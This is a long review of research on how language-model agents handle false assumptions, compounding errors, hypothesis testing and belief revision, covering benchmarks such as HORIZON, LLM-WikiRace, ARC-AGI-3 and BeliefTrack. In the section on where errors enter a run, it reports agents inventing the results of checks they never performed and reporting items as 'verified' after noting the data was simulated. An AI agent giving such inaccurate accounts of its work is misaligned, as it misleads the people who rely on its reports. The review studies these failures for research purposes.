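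The fitted curve may also explain part of the gap. METR uses a logistic curve, in which the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)ᵇ, where h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on b. Ord's ratio corresponds to a b of 1.22, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 correspond to a b of 0.58. The steepness is hard to estimate when a model fails few of the long tasks, so the ratio is uncertain for strong models.

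If an agent's failure rate rose as it worked, the ratio would be above 0.32. The low ratios are therefore no evidence that agents become more error-prone during a task, but differences in difficulty could hide such an effect. Detecting it requires an experiment in which every step is equally hard.

### Carrying out a plan that is already known

In an experiment of this kind, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model therefore had the plan and the knowledge it needed, and only had to carry out the plan.

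All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. The largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was entirely correct, but their accuracy at that turn fell as the share of wrong answers increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. They also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including simulated household tasks and online shopping.

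Reasoning models were much less affected by earlier mistakes. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Their training may have made them aim for the correct answer instead of the most likely continuation. But their reasoning also didn't refer to their earlier answers, which may have limited the influence of those answers. Removing the history also reduced the effect of earlier mistakes in ordinary models, while telling them to check their own answers did not fully remove it.

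In another test, the models received many words at once. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error every 10,000 steps.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this experiment on the frontier models of 2026, so it is unclear whether they are all free of self-conditioning. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines a related failure, in which small models repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. It cites work by Yang in which a retry was more likely to fail when the failed attempt was still in the context.

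The running-total experiment also doesn't capture how a real agent's mistakes can change the world as well as the transcript. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that work on self-conditioning has used altered histories without an environment that mistakes could affect. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, removing the deletion from its history doesn't restore the file and leaves the agent falsely believing that the file still exists.

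Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Their experiment therefore tests whether old errors cause new ones, but not whether a model would notice and correct an old error.

### How many failures come from false assumptions?

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines why agents fail on longer tasks. Its benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. It lengthens tasks by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 1,137 of 3,132 runs, or 36.3%.

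On the robot tasks, the GPT-5 agent's success rate fell much faster than it would have if errors were independent. The agent succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest length, and then 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew. If each increase had added another task of the same difficulty, independent errors would have given about 86%, 79% and 74%. But the model wrote its whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so the agent had no opportunity to see a mistake and respond.

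A language model acted as a judge and assigned the 1,995 failures to seven categories:

- *Environment*: something changes or goes wrong, and the agent may not detect it.
- *Instruction*: the instruction is unclear, or the agent understands only part of it.
- *False assumption*: the agent relies on something it has not checked.
- *Planning error*: the agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order.
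- *Catastrophic forgetting*: the agent stops following a requirement it received earlier.
- *History error accumulation*: the agent builds on an earlier mistake.
- *Memory limitation*: the agent loses information that it needs.

Planning errors were the largest category, at 64.9% of failures for GPT-5-mini and 46.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Wang, Bai and colleagues report that false assumptions caused 1.4% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 5.4% of Claude's on websites, and 7.5% of GPT-5-mini's on databases. They give no overall figure for false assumptions, but their totals for groups of categories imply at most 2.5% of failures for GPT-5-mini and 4.4% for Claude.

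These figures probably understate the problem, because other categories also include unchecked beliefs. Environment failures made up 32.5% of Claude's total, and many of them would count as false assumptions in a wider sense. For example, an agent may believe a new web page has loaded when it is still on the old one, or write database queries from an outdated description of the tables.

The judge's reliability is also uncertain. Wang, Bai and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.61 between two human experts and 0.84 between the judge and one human. Both figures come from samples of 40 failed runs. If about 3% of failures are false assumptions, 40 runs would contain only one or two, so these scores provide almost no evidence of how well the judge recognises them.

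The paper's totals are also inconsistent. It attributes 27.5% of all failures to memory limitations, forgetting and false assumptions together, but its figures for the two models imply about 15%. The results are better evidence that planning errors are common among these older agents than of the exact share of failures caused by false assumptions.

### Where errors enter a run

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems back to the earliest error that contributed to each failure. In the 88 runs that came from a public collection called Who&When, this error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run.

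In 42% of the 95 runs, the first error was a bad decision made with adequate information. In another 26%, an agent invented something, such as a fact or the result of a check it had never performed. In 11%, an agent misread or ignored an observation.

Evidence against the error appeared before the final failure in 68 runs (72%). The agents acted on it in only seven of these. In 41, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, which suggests that it did not notice it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

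Changing the plan often didn't help either. In 34 runs the agents responded to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response completely removed the false information from their working state. They typically chose a different next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem returned in another form. Restoring an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have made the same error again.

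Wang, Wen and colleagues also describe a run from another collection in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then waited 81 turns for Alex to reply. Checking the recipient's name would have shown the agent that it had not messaged Alex.

The study includes only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents use contrary evidence to correct an error and finish the task. Knowing that a run failed also makes it easier to recognise which evidence was important.

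Claude, a language model, made all the annotations, and the paper doesn't report checking them against human annotations made with the same method. The Who&When collection includes human labels for the decisive mistake in each run, and Claude's choice was within one step of the human label in 59% of cases. It was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. Some difference is expected because the human annotators looked for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, and that step may come after the first error.

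Some failures had little to do with the agents' beliefs. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs from the Magentic-One system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Researchers who assume every wrong answer came from an agent will misidentify the cause of these failures.

### Noticing a loop and continuing

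*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a game in which the player tries to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. The model had up to 30 steps. At each step, it saw the title of the current page, the target, the pages it had already visited and up to 50 links.

Gemini 3.1, the best model tested, won 96% of games when the shortest route was three or four links long, 70% when it was five or six, and 29% when it was seven or eight. If the failure rate per link were constant, a model that won 96% of the shortest games would win about 92% of the longest. Longer routes often lead to more obscure pages, so missing knowledge probably explains some of the gap between 92% and 29%.

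The models also had trouble changing course. Ziomek and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 18 games each. Each model returned to a page it had already visited in more than 60% of its games, and nearly always noted the repetition in its reasoning. In many of these games, the model then kept alternating between neighbouring pages until it ran out of steps.

In one game, Gemini 3 was looking for Rojhuwas, a village in the Bawal area of India's Rewari district. It expected the Bawal page to list local villages. When it found no link to Rojhuwas there, it went to the Rewari page, then back to Bawal. At step 14 it noted that it had not found a list of villages, but it kept acting on its original expectation. It clicked on Bawal again and spent most of the remaining game moving between the two pages.

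Gemini 3 revisited a page in 86% of the hardest games. It won only 10% of those games but all of the others. Claude Opus 4.5 revisited a page in 92% of the hardest games. The paper's main text gives its win rate in those games as 1%, but an appendix gives 12%, which fits its overall success rate of 18%.

These figures don't show that loops caused the losses, because a difficult game also gives a model more reason to turn back. Returning to a page to try a different link can be sensible. In another game, Gemini 3 reached the Parthenon page three times. It chose Athens on the first two visits, but on the third it recognised the loop, chose Ephesus and won. In the easiest games, Gemini 3 recovered from 62% of its loops.

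The design of the game may also make loops more likely. The prompt listed the pages the model had visited but left out its earlier reasoning, so it could show that the model had been to Bawal but not why it had chosen that page. Ziomek and colleagues did not test whether keeping that reasoning in the prompt would help models escape loops.

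## Tests in which the agent must discover the rules

When nobody tells an agent the rules, it has to guess a rule, choose actions that could prove the guess wrong, and abandon the guess if it fails. A planner with a complete and accurate description of the world can skip this. Language models did badly on many tests of this kind until early 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was completing unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person. It is less clear whether the skill extends beyond games of that type.

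### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason published a simple test of this kind in 1960. The experimenter told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. Participants tried to discover the rule by proposing their own triples, and the experimenter said whether each one fit. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

Suppose a player guesses that the rule is "even numbers going up by two". She might test three triples:

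| Triple | Answer her guess predicts | Answer she gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 10, 12 | yes | yes |
| 3, 2, 1 | no | no |
| 1, 4, 9 | no | yes |

Suppose she starts out 80% sure of her guess and gives the other 20% to "any increasing numbers". After the first two answers she should still be 80% sure, because both rules predict them. The third answer refutes her guess.

A positive test is a triple that fits the player's current guess, and a negative test is one that doesn't. When the guess is too narrow, as it is here, only a negative test can refute it. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that when the guess is too broad, only a positive test can. If the hidden rule were "even numbers going up by two" and the player guessed "any increasing numbers", every triple outside her guess would get the "no" she expected. She would have to try a triple that fits her guess, such as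 1, 4, 9, to discover her mistake. A player doesn't know whether her guess is too narrow or too broad, so she needs both kinds of test.

Only 6 of Wason's 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 eventually found the correct one. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the six averaged 1.79 negative tests for every positive one, while the others averaged 0.24 before their first announcement.

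### Do language models try to refute their guesses?

Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of the task to 11 language models, counting the reasoning and ordinary modes of the same model separately. Each model played 80 games, with rules such as "all prime numbers". In each game, it alternated between guessing the rule and testing a triple, up to 45 times, and succeeded if any guess was right.

Every model ran more positive tests than negative ones. The number of negative tests per positive test ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a ratio of 0.66. Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, but other abilities clearly mattered too. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

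Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two prompts based on methods psychologists developed for people. In the first, the model must pick a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. In the second, it must find two complementary rules, called DAX and MED, so that a triple that doesn't fit one rule is an example of the other. The prompts raised the average success rate of the six reasoning models from 42% to 56%. Among the five ordinary models, the first prompt helped slightly and the second made results worse. In most cases the prompts also increased the ratio of negative to positive tests, which is some evidence that too few negative tests had limited the reasoning models' success.

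Newer models look better on this point. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with words, because models have probably read about the original puzzle. In one game, the player sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis". All three are vertebrates, but the hidden rule is "animals". The player has 20 turns and can keep going after a wrong guess.

Of the 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75 of 100 games. Only 27% of its tests were positive, so it usually looked for cases that could refute its guess. Models without extended reasoning used positive tests 66% to 82% of the time, and the best of them solved 41% of games. Across all 12 models, success correlated strongly with negative testing.

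But refuting a guess only helps if the player then finds a better one. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model, refuted its own guess in 59% of tests, compared with about 50% for GPT-5.2-Chat, but still solved fewer games. In the games they lost, models more often proposed rules that partly overlapped with the right one, with neither rule containing the other. They also tried rules about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one spelling rule in 92% of the games it lost. However, lost games run for all 20 turns, so models have more time to try strange rules after the sensible ones have failed.

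### When someone corrects the evidence

In *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one answer is false, whereas every answer in Wason's task is true. Their benchmark has 474 games, each at five levels of difficulty. In each game, the model receives instructions and asks questions to find something hidden. In a simple example, the hidden thing is a number from 1 to 4, and the model may ask whether it is odd or greater than 2. In 210 of the games, the model must infer a hidden rule or pattern from examples.

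In one version, which Fan and colleagues call counterfactual revision, the game answers the model's second question falsely and openly corrects the answer a turn later. The model should then drop whatever it inferred from the false answer and keep its other conclusions. All four models tested did worse in this version than in the normal games.

| Model | Average turns when successful, normal games | Success in normal games | Success with a corrected answer |
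| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8 | 74% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 49% | 37% |
| Qwen3-max | 10.1 | 44% | 36% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 13.6 | 45% | 40% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that models often fail to update their reasoning when the evidence changes, but some of the losses may have other causes. In their published protocol, the correction appears to arrive with the game's reply to the next question, so a model that submitted its answer straight after the second question would lose without seeing the correction. The models that normally finish in the fewest turns also lost the most, as one would expect if this happened often. A single wrongly formatted reply also ends a game, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 316 runs that way. Sorting the failures by whether the model had seen the correction would show how many were failures to revise a belief.

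A second experiment gave the models every available answer and asked them which ones they could do without. Gemini 3.1 Pro discarded 83% of the answers on average. When it had to solve the games using only the answers it kept, its success rate fell from 71% to 49%. A model that cannot tell which evidence its conclusion depends on will also have trouble working out what to change when some of that evidence is false.

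### Exploring without a goal

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, separate learning the rules from using them. In their protocol, WorldTest, an agent first explores an environment without any goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. When the agent decides it is ready, it takes a test in a modified version of the environment. AutumnBench applies WorldTest to 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and sandcastle building. Each world has three tests, in which the agent must fill in a hidden part of a scene, spot when a rule changes, or reach a target arrangement.

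The study compared 517 people with five models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. People did better in every environment and on every type of test. However, the models were compared with a good human player, because the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, roughly the fourth best. Each model attempted each problem only once.

How people and models explored is more informative than their scores. Resetting an environment to its start lets a player run a controlled experiment by repeating the same moves with one change. People reset every environment at least once and tended to repeat similar moves afterwards. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 environments. People also spent about an eighth of their distinct actions waiting to see what the environment would do by itself, whereas no model spent more than 7% on resets and waiting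 combined. Warrier and colleagues suggest that the models did not treat resetting and waiting as ways to learn, but note that their data cannot show that resetting caused people's better scores.

In the test with a partly hidden scene, some models also recognised that what they saw contradicted a rule they had learned, but still used that rule to make their predictions. The evidence for this comes from reading the models' reasoning, and Warrier and colleagues do not report how often it happened.

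### Hidden rules with noise and shifts

AutumnBench gives the player accurate observations. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026) introduces a game in which the agent also has to decide whether to believe what it sees. The agent must collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the 5 × 5 block of grid squares around it, and up to 20% of those squares may appear incorrectly. Every 25 steps the conditions may shift, changing how reliably actions work, and every 50 steps the agent may jump to another part of the map.

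Some squares are "rule tiles". If the agent uses one while it has plenty of energy, the tile produces a key half the time. If the agent is low on energy and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard too. The agent knows that a tile may turn into a key, a hazard or nothing, but not what determines the outcome. The default map contains only two keys, so the agent usually has to experiment to get the third. The agent can also use energy to see further or reveal hidden squares.

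| Model | Success on 6 × 6 | Success on 8 × 8 | Success on 10 × 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

No model won more than half its games at any grid size, and the ranking changed with the size. GPT-5 mini was last among the four stronger models on the two smaller grids but beat GPT-5.2 on the largest. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute the changes in ranking to strategy. GPT-5 mini spent more of its early moves looking around, and its wins took fewer steps than the other models' wins. Early on, Qwen3 used much of its energy trying out tiles without first gathering information about them.

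These differences in strategy are real, but the changes in ranking may be mostly chance. Each percentage comes from 50 games and has a standard error of about 7 points. Even Gemini 3 Flash's 14-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro on the middle grid is only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied one difficulty at a time and found some odd results, such as GPT-5.2 winning nearly every game when it jumped to another square every ten steps. They ran five games per setting, so one game changes the success rate by 20 points.

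The prompt includes a warning that observations may be misleading and that the world may change, so the agent doesn't have to think of these possibilities itself. The agent also has little ability to carry a theory from one step to the next, because it may output only an action, without explanation, and receives a short list of its recent actions and events at each step. It may therefore have to work out again what a rule tile does each time it encounters one.

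### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known test of this kind. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released it in March 2026. It consists of games without instructions, so the agent must work out what the objects are, what the inputs do and how to complete a level. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the agent sees one or more 64 × 64 grids of colours and a list of available inputs, such as directions, clicks or undo. In one game, FT09, small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Each game has several levels, which share basic rules but add new objects or constraints.

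*VISTA* (2026) describes how the score depends on the number of actions the agent takes compared with people playing the game for the first time. An agent gets 100% for a level if it matches the human number of actions, up to 115% if it uses fewer, and less than 100% if it uses more. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and the score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that finishes only the first three of eight levels therefore scores less than 37.5% on that game, however few actions it takes.

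Counting actions toward the score penalizes blind search. In the benchmark's 2025 preview, the number of actions served only as a tiebreaker, and *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a game. With that many steps, an agent can try a huge number of combinations without understanding any of them. ARC Prize describes the newer measure as how efficiently a player turns information from the environment into a working strategy.

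People can solve all the games, but at first models could solve almost none. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives the best score at release as 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July, ARC Prize reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. All these scores come from games that ARC Prize has not published.

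### How the early models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, examined 160 recorded games by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. According to traeai, a site that reposted the analysis, ARC Prize's staff wrote out a winning strategy for each game, used AI coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

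One common failure was what ARC Prize calls "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model correctly identified what an action did at that moment but inferred the wrong general rule from it. This resembles the Wason player who learns that 8, 10, 12 fits the rule and becomes surer that the rule is "even numbers going up by two". Some models also kept a wrong idea, and others dropped a correct one. Another failure, according to a note by the blogger ddxgz, was to treat a new game as a familiar one from the training data.

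ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. A model can check a rule written this way against the next screen.

### Two harnesses, two scores

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from two ways of managing the model's context, both described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Standard harness carries forward notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations so the model can reuse its earlier work.

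The adapter runs were also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that when both harnesses solved a game at the same reasoning setting, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. Even with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

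These results suggest that many of Astra's failures on the Standard harness came from losing information it had gained. Notes and compaction summaries can both leave out the evidence for a conclusion. The 96.7% score makes this explanation more plausible. With reasoning effort at "none", there should be little reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from keeping the record of earlier moves and their results. Ziomek and colleagues' Wikipedia players, which saw the pages they had visited but not their earlier reasoning, may have been at a similar disadvantage.

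The comparison doesn't show which part of the adapter was responsible, since the adapter changes both what the model keeps and how the harness shortens it. The harness also explains only part of the progress, because on the Standard harness Astra scored 62.7% and OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes the two harnesses.

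Other developers have also reported large effects from the harness. *DiG-bench* (2026) cites a July post by OpenAI whose title says that two settings tripled its ARC-AGI-3 scores, and *Witness* (2026) cites a claim of about 99% on the public games with "the right harness". An evaluation of whether a model can revise its theories therefore also tests whether its harness keeps the evidence the model needs.

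### General skill or a familiar kind of game?

Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This figure must come from the adapter runs, because an agent that did so well could not have scored only 62.7%. In a statement published by OpenAI, Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, called the result "a meaningful step change" in how efficiently the model learns as well as in how well it plays. There is good reason to take this seriously, because the games were unpublished and an agent that kept acting on wrong theories would waste actions and lose points. Earlier models had also been trained on a great deal of text about games, yet they scored below 1%.

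An agent may finish an ARC-AGI-3 game in few actions because it quickly drops a wrong theory, or because it has met many games with similar rules and guesses the right one almost immediately, leaving it little to revise. The score is the same in both cases. A developer could bring about the second case by training an agent on thousands of similar games, since the games share a format and ARC Prize has published 25 of them. To tell the two cases apart, researchers could count the false theories in the model's reasoning and measure how many actions it took to drop each one after the first evidence against it.

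Results on a different type of task would also help. If Astra has a general ability to revise hypotheses, it should do well on AutumnBench, where it must decide what to learn, and on the noisy grid game, where it should sometimes doubt its observations. The published studies of both tests used older models, whose low scores are weak evidence of how Astra would do. Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3 is only indirect evidence.

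All these tests also make it easier to recognize that an assumption may be wrong than it usually is in real work. A player of Wason's task or ARC-AGI-3 knows from the start that there is a rule to find and that its first idea may be wrong. An agent repairing a company's software may have a description of the system that was correct last month but is now out of date, with nothing in its instructions to suggest the change.

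## Experiments that contradict an agent's belief midway

Researchers test whether an agent will discover an outdated assumption by letting it form a belief, then making the belief false or showing the agent evidence against it. In these experiments, some agents keep a belief after good evidence has refuted it, and others abandon a correct belief for no good reason. A model can have both faults, but many tests detect only one.

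### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, researchers stop an agent partway through a task, change one thing, and let it continue. The change may be a false search result, an explicit correction of an earlier fact, or a tool that stops working. In the best designs, researchers also let the agent continue from the same point without the change, because the agent might have failed anyway.

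Because researchers know what they changed and when, they can look for which of the four steps in questioning an assumption failed. An agent that never mentions the conflict probably didn't notice it, though it may have noticed without writing so. The agent's later conclusions and actions show whether it revised its belief and changed its plan. To learn whether it treated the belief as possibly false from the start, researchers have to look at what it did before the change, such as whether it kept an alternative ready.

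Only some of the results come from recent, powerful models. The experiments on failing tools and edited histories include GPT-5.5, and a test of planning under hidden constraints includes GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most detailed results on when models keep or update beliefs come from two small models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. None of the experiments includes GPT-6 Astra, so they cannot show whether its success on ARC-AGI-3 carries over to this kind of problem.

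### One false search result

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, starts from runs in which an agent correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers replaced one tool result that the answer depended on with a false one, then let the agent continue with unaltered tools. For example, an agent comparing the ages of two bridges might read that one opened in 1980 instead of 1890.

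The experiment covered 3,175 altered runs, with three models and six kinds of corruption. The agent reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. In 54.8% of the judged runs, or about five in eight of those it got right, it did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed when a result was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually failed to notice a false result that was fluently written.

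An agent can recover silently if a later search returns the right date and the agent uses it without comparing it with the old one. The agent may also know the answer from training, since the questions are about facts in Wikipedia. In either case, the final answer doesn't show that the agent has stopped believing the false result.

This does little harm when the task ends with that answer. In a longer task, the false date stays in the context, and the agent may use it fifty steps later to estimate when the bridge needs repairs. Compaction may keep the false date and drop the true one, because nothing in the context marks either as wrong. The agent also has no recorded reason to distrust the source next time. Even if every recovery were complete, an agent that recovers from 87.5% of such errors would succeed only about half the time on a task with five of them, assuming the recoveries were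 independent.

The choice of model mattered most. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%. Both are old models, so newer ones may recover more often. But every run began as a success, so the agent could already answer the question. Recovery is likely to be harder on tasks near the limit of an agent's ability.

In other cases, the agent already has the right answer when a tool contradicts it. *ToolGate* (2026) tested this by having Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that answers questions about images, commit to an answer before and after a tool call. In 309 cases, the first answer was right and the tool was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%).

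Ignoring tools would be a poor remedy. If a tool is right 80% of the time and a model always adopts its answer, the model will also be right 80% of the time. That is an improvement for a model that was right 50% of the time on its own, but a decline for one that was right 95% of the time. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports this pattern in its experiments. The models' readiness to revise their answers corrected weak beliefs but also overwrote strong, correct ones. Most of the damage occurred when the model's own support for its answer was stronger than the tool's expected support.

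### Telling clinging from yielding

An agent clings if it keeps a belief that the evidence has refuted. It yields if it gives up a belief because of a message that provides no good reason to do so. To measure both, a test needs cases in which the agent should change its belief and cases in which it should not. Suppose three agents take such a test:

| Agent | Changes its belief when it should | Changes its belief when it should not |
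| --- | --- | --- |
| Clings | 20% | 5% |
| Yields | 95% | 80% |
| Weighs the evidence | 90% | 10% |

The yielding agent would rank first on a test with only valid corrections, and the clinging agent on a test with only misleading claims. The gap between the two columns is a better measure of judgement. It is 15 points for each of the first two agents and 80 for the third. Researchers also have to check the agent's new belief, because an agent can replace one false belief with another.

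*Belief Revision* (2024), an early test, gave about 30 models premises that supported a conclusion, then a further premise that undermined it in some cases but not in others. It reports that the models generally had trouble revising their conclusions appropriately.

*AGM-Bench* used 2,400 artificial reasoning problems to test whether seven models follow separate rules of rational belief revision. All seven usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions. But they regularly broke inclusion, the rule against adding unsupported beliefs, and preservation, the rule against dropping beliefs that the new information doesn't affect. For example, a driver who hears that a bridge is closed would break preservation if she also stopped believing that the pharmacy closes at six.

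When the models had to make several revisions in a row, they kept information that a later message had withdrawn and dropped beliefs that the message did not affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were better than ordinary chat models at a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. Both date from early 2025, so this may no longer be true of the best models. These errors still show why it is not enough to measure whether an agent accepts new information, since an agent that believes everything it reads would score perfectly.

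### When to update, keep or ignore

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark in which a program can calculate the correct belief after every message. The model receives a list of possible answers and must repeatedly name every one that the evidence still allows. The answers are rules about triples of numbers in one task, as in Wason's puzzle, and faults in an electrical circuit in the other.

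Suppose the circuit has a battery, a switch and two resistors in parallel. A meter shows current in the main circuit, which rules out a dead battery and an open switch. It then shows no current through the first resistor, which leaves either a break in that resistor or a short circuit in the other. If a message now corrects the first reading to zero, the model should drop both resistor faults and reconsider a dead battery and an open switch.

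BeliefTrack tests three situations. The model may receive more evidence that changes nothing, so it should keep its list. It may receive a correction, as in the circuit example, so it should update the list. Or it may receive irrelevant text, such as an appeal to authority, which it should ignore. The main results come from two small models:

| Failure rate | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, circuits | Qwen3.5-9B, rules | Qwen3.5-9B, circuits |
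| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping the list | 99.0% | 99.0% | 47.0% | 43.2% |
| Updating after a correction | 98.0% | 98.0% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Ignoring irrelevant text | 97.0% | 97.0% | 83.7% | 95.4% |

These rates are high partly because each model attempted every problem three times and failed it if any attempt went wrong. If repeated attempts at the same problem are independent, a 60% failure rate means that between 26% and 60% of individual attempts failed.

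The scores for keeping and updating also don't reliably distinguish a model that keeps a wrong belief from one that gives up a right belief too easily. A model fails an update problem if its list is wrong after the correction, whether it kept the old list or switched to a different wrong one. It can fail a keeping problem even if its list was already wrong before the redundant evidence arrived. Researchers could separate these cases by comparing each wrong list with the model's previous one.

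A follow-up in which the models ranked every possible answer gives better evidence that they cling to earlier beliefs. When the models failed to update, they often kept answers near the bottom of the ranking even though the correction had made those answers possible again. They also failed more often when more messages separated the false evidence from its correction. An agent that discovers an early mistake late in a task faces the same kind of gap.

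The test with irrelevant text measures yielding more directly, because a failure counts only if the model got the same problem right without that text. Claims of authority increased failures the most, and text that encouraged the model's existing prediction usually had the second-largest effect. Deadlines and emotional appeals had less effect. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, some failures would occur by chance, but the researchers also ran a condition without added text for comparison.

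There is less evidence about larger models. In a pilot with 135 rule problems containing irrelevant text, the error rate was 20.0% for GPT-5.2, 31.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 46.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus. These error rates don't measure how often each model would fail to accept a valid correction. Training the small models on the correct lists considerably reduced all three kinds of failure.

### How far a belief should move

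Evidence in BeliefTrack either rules out an answer or leaves it possible. Most evidence only makes a belief more or less likely, so an agent also has to decide how much to change the belief. Poker tests this because an opponent's bets are evidence about their cards. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B during two-player games and compared them with two calculations, one that used only the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions.

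The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the calculation that ignored the opponent's actions. It gave weak, or "trash", hands a probability of 17%, while the reference calculation gave 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their size was almost uncorrelated with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06).

Ilanyan and Jain call this belief inertia, but the model updated its belief by roughly the same amount whatever the evidence, so it would overreact to weak evidence and could still underreact to strong evidence. The average update size would not reveal this. Researchers need to compare each update with the one the evidence justified, and check whether the updates are mostly too small, too large or unrelated to the evidence.

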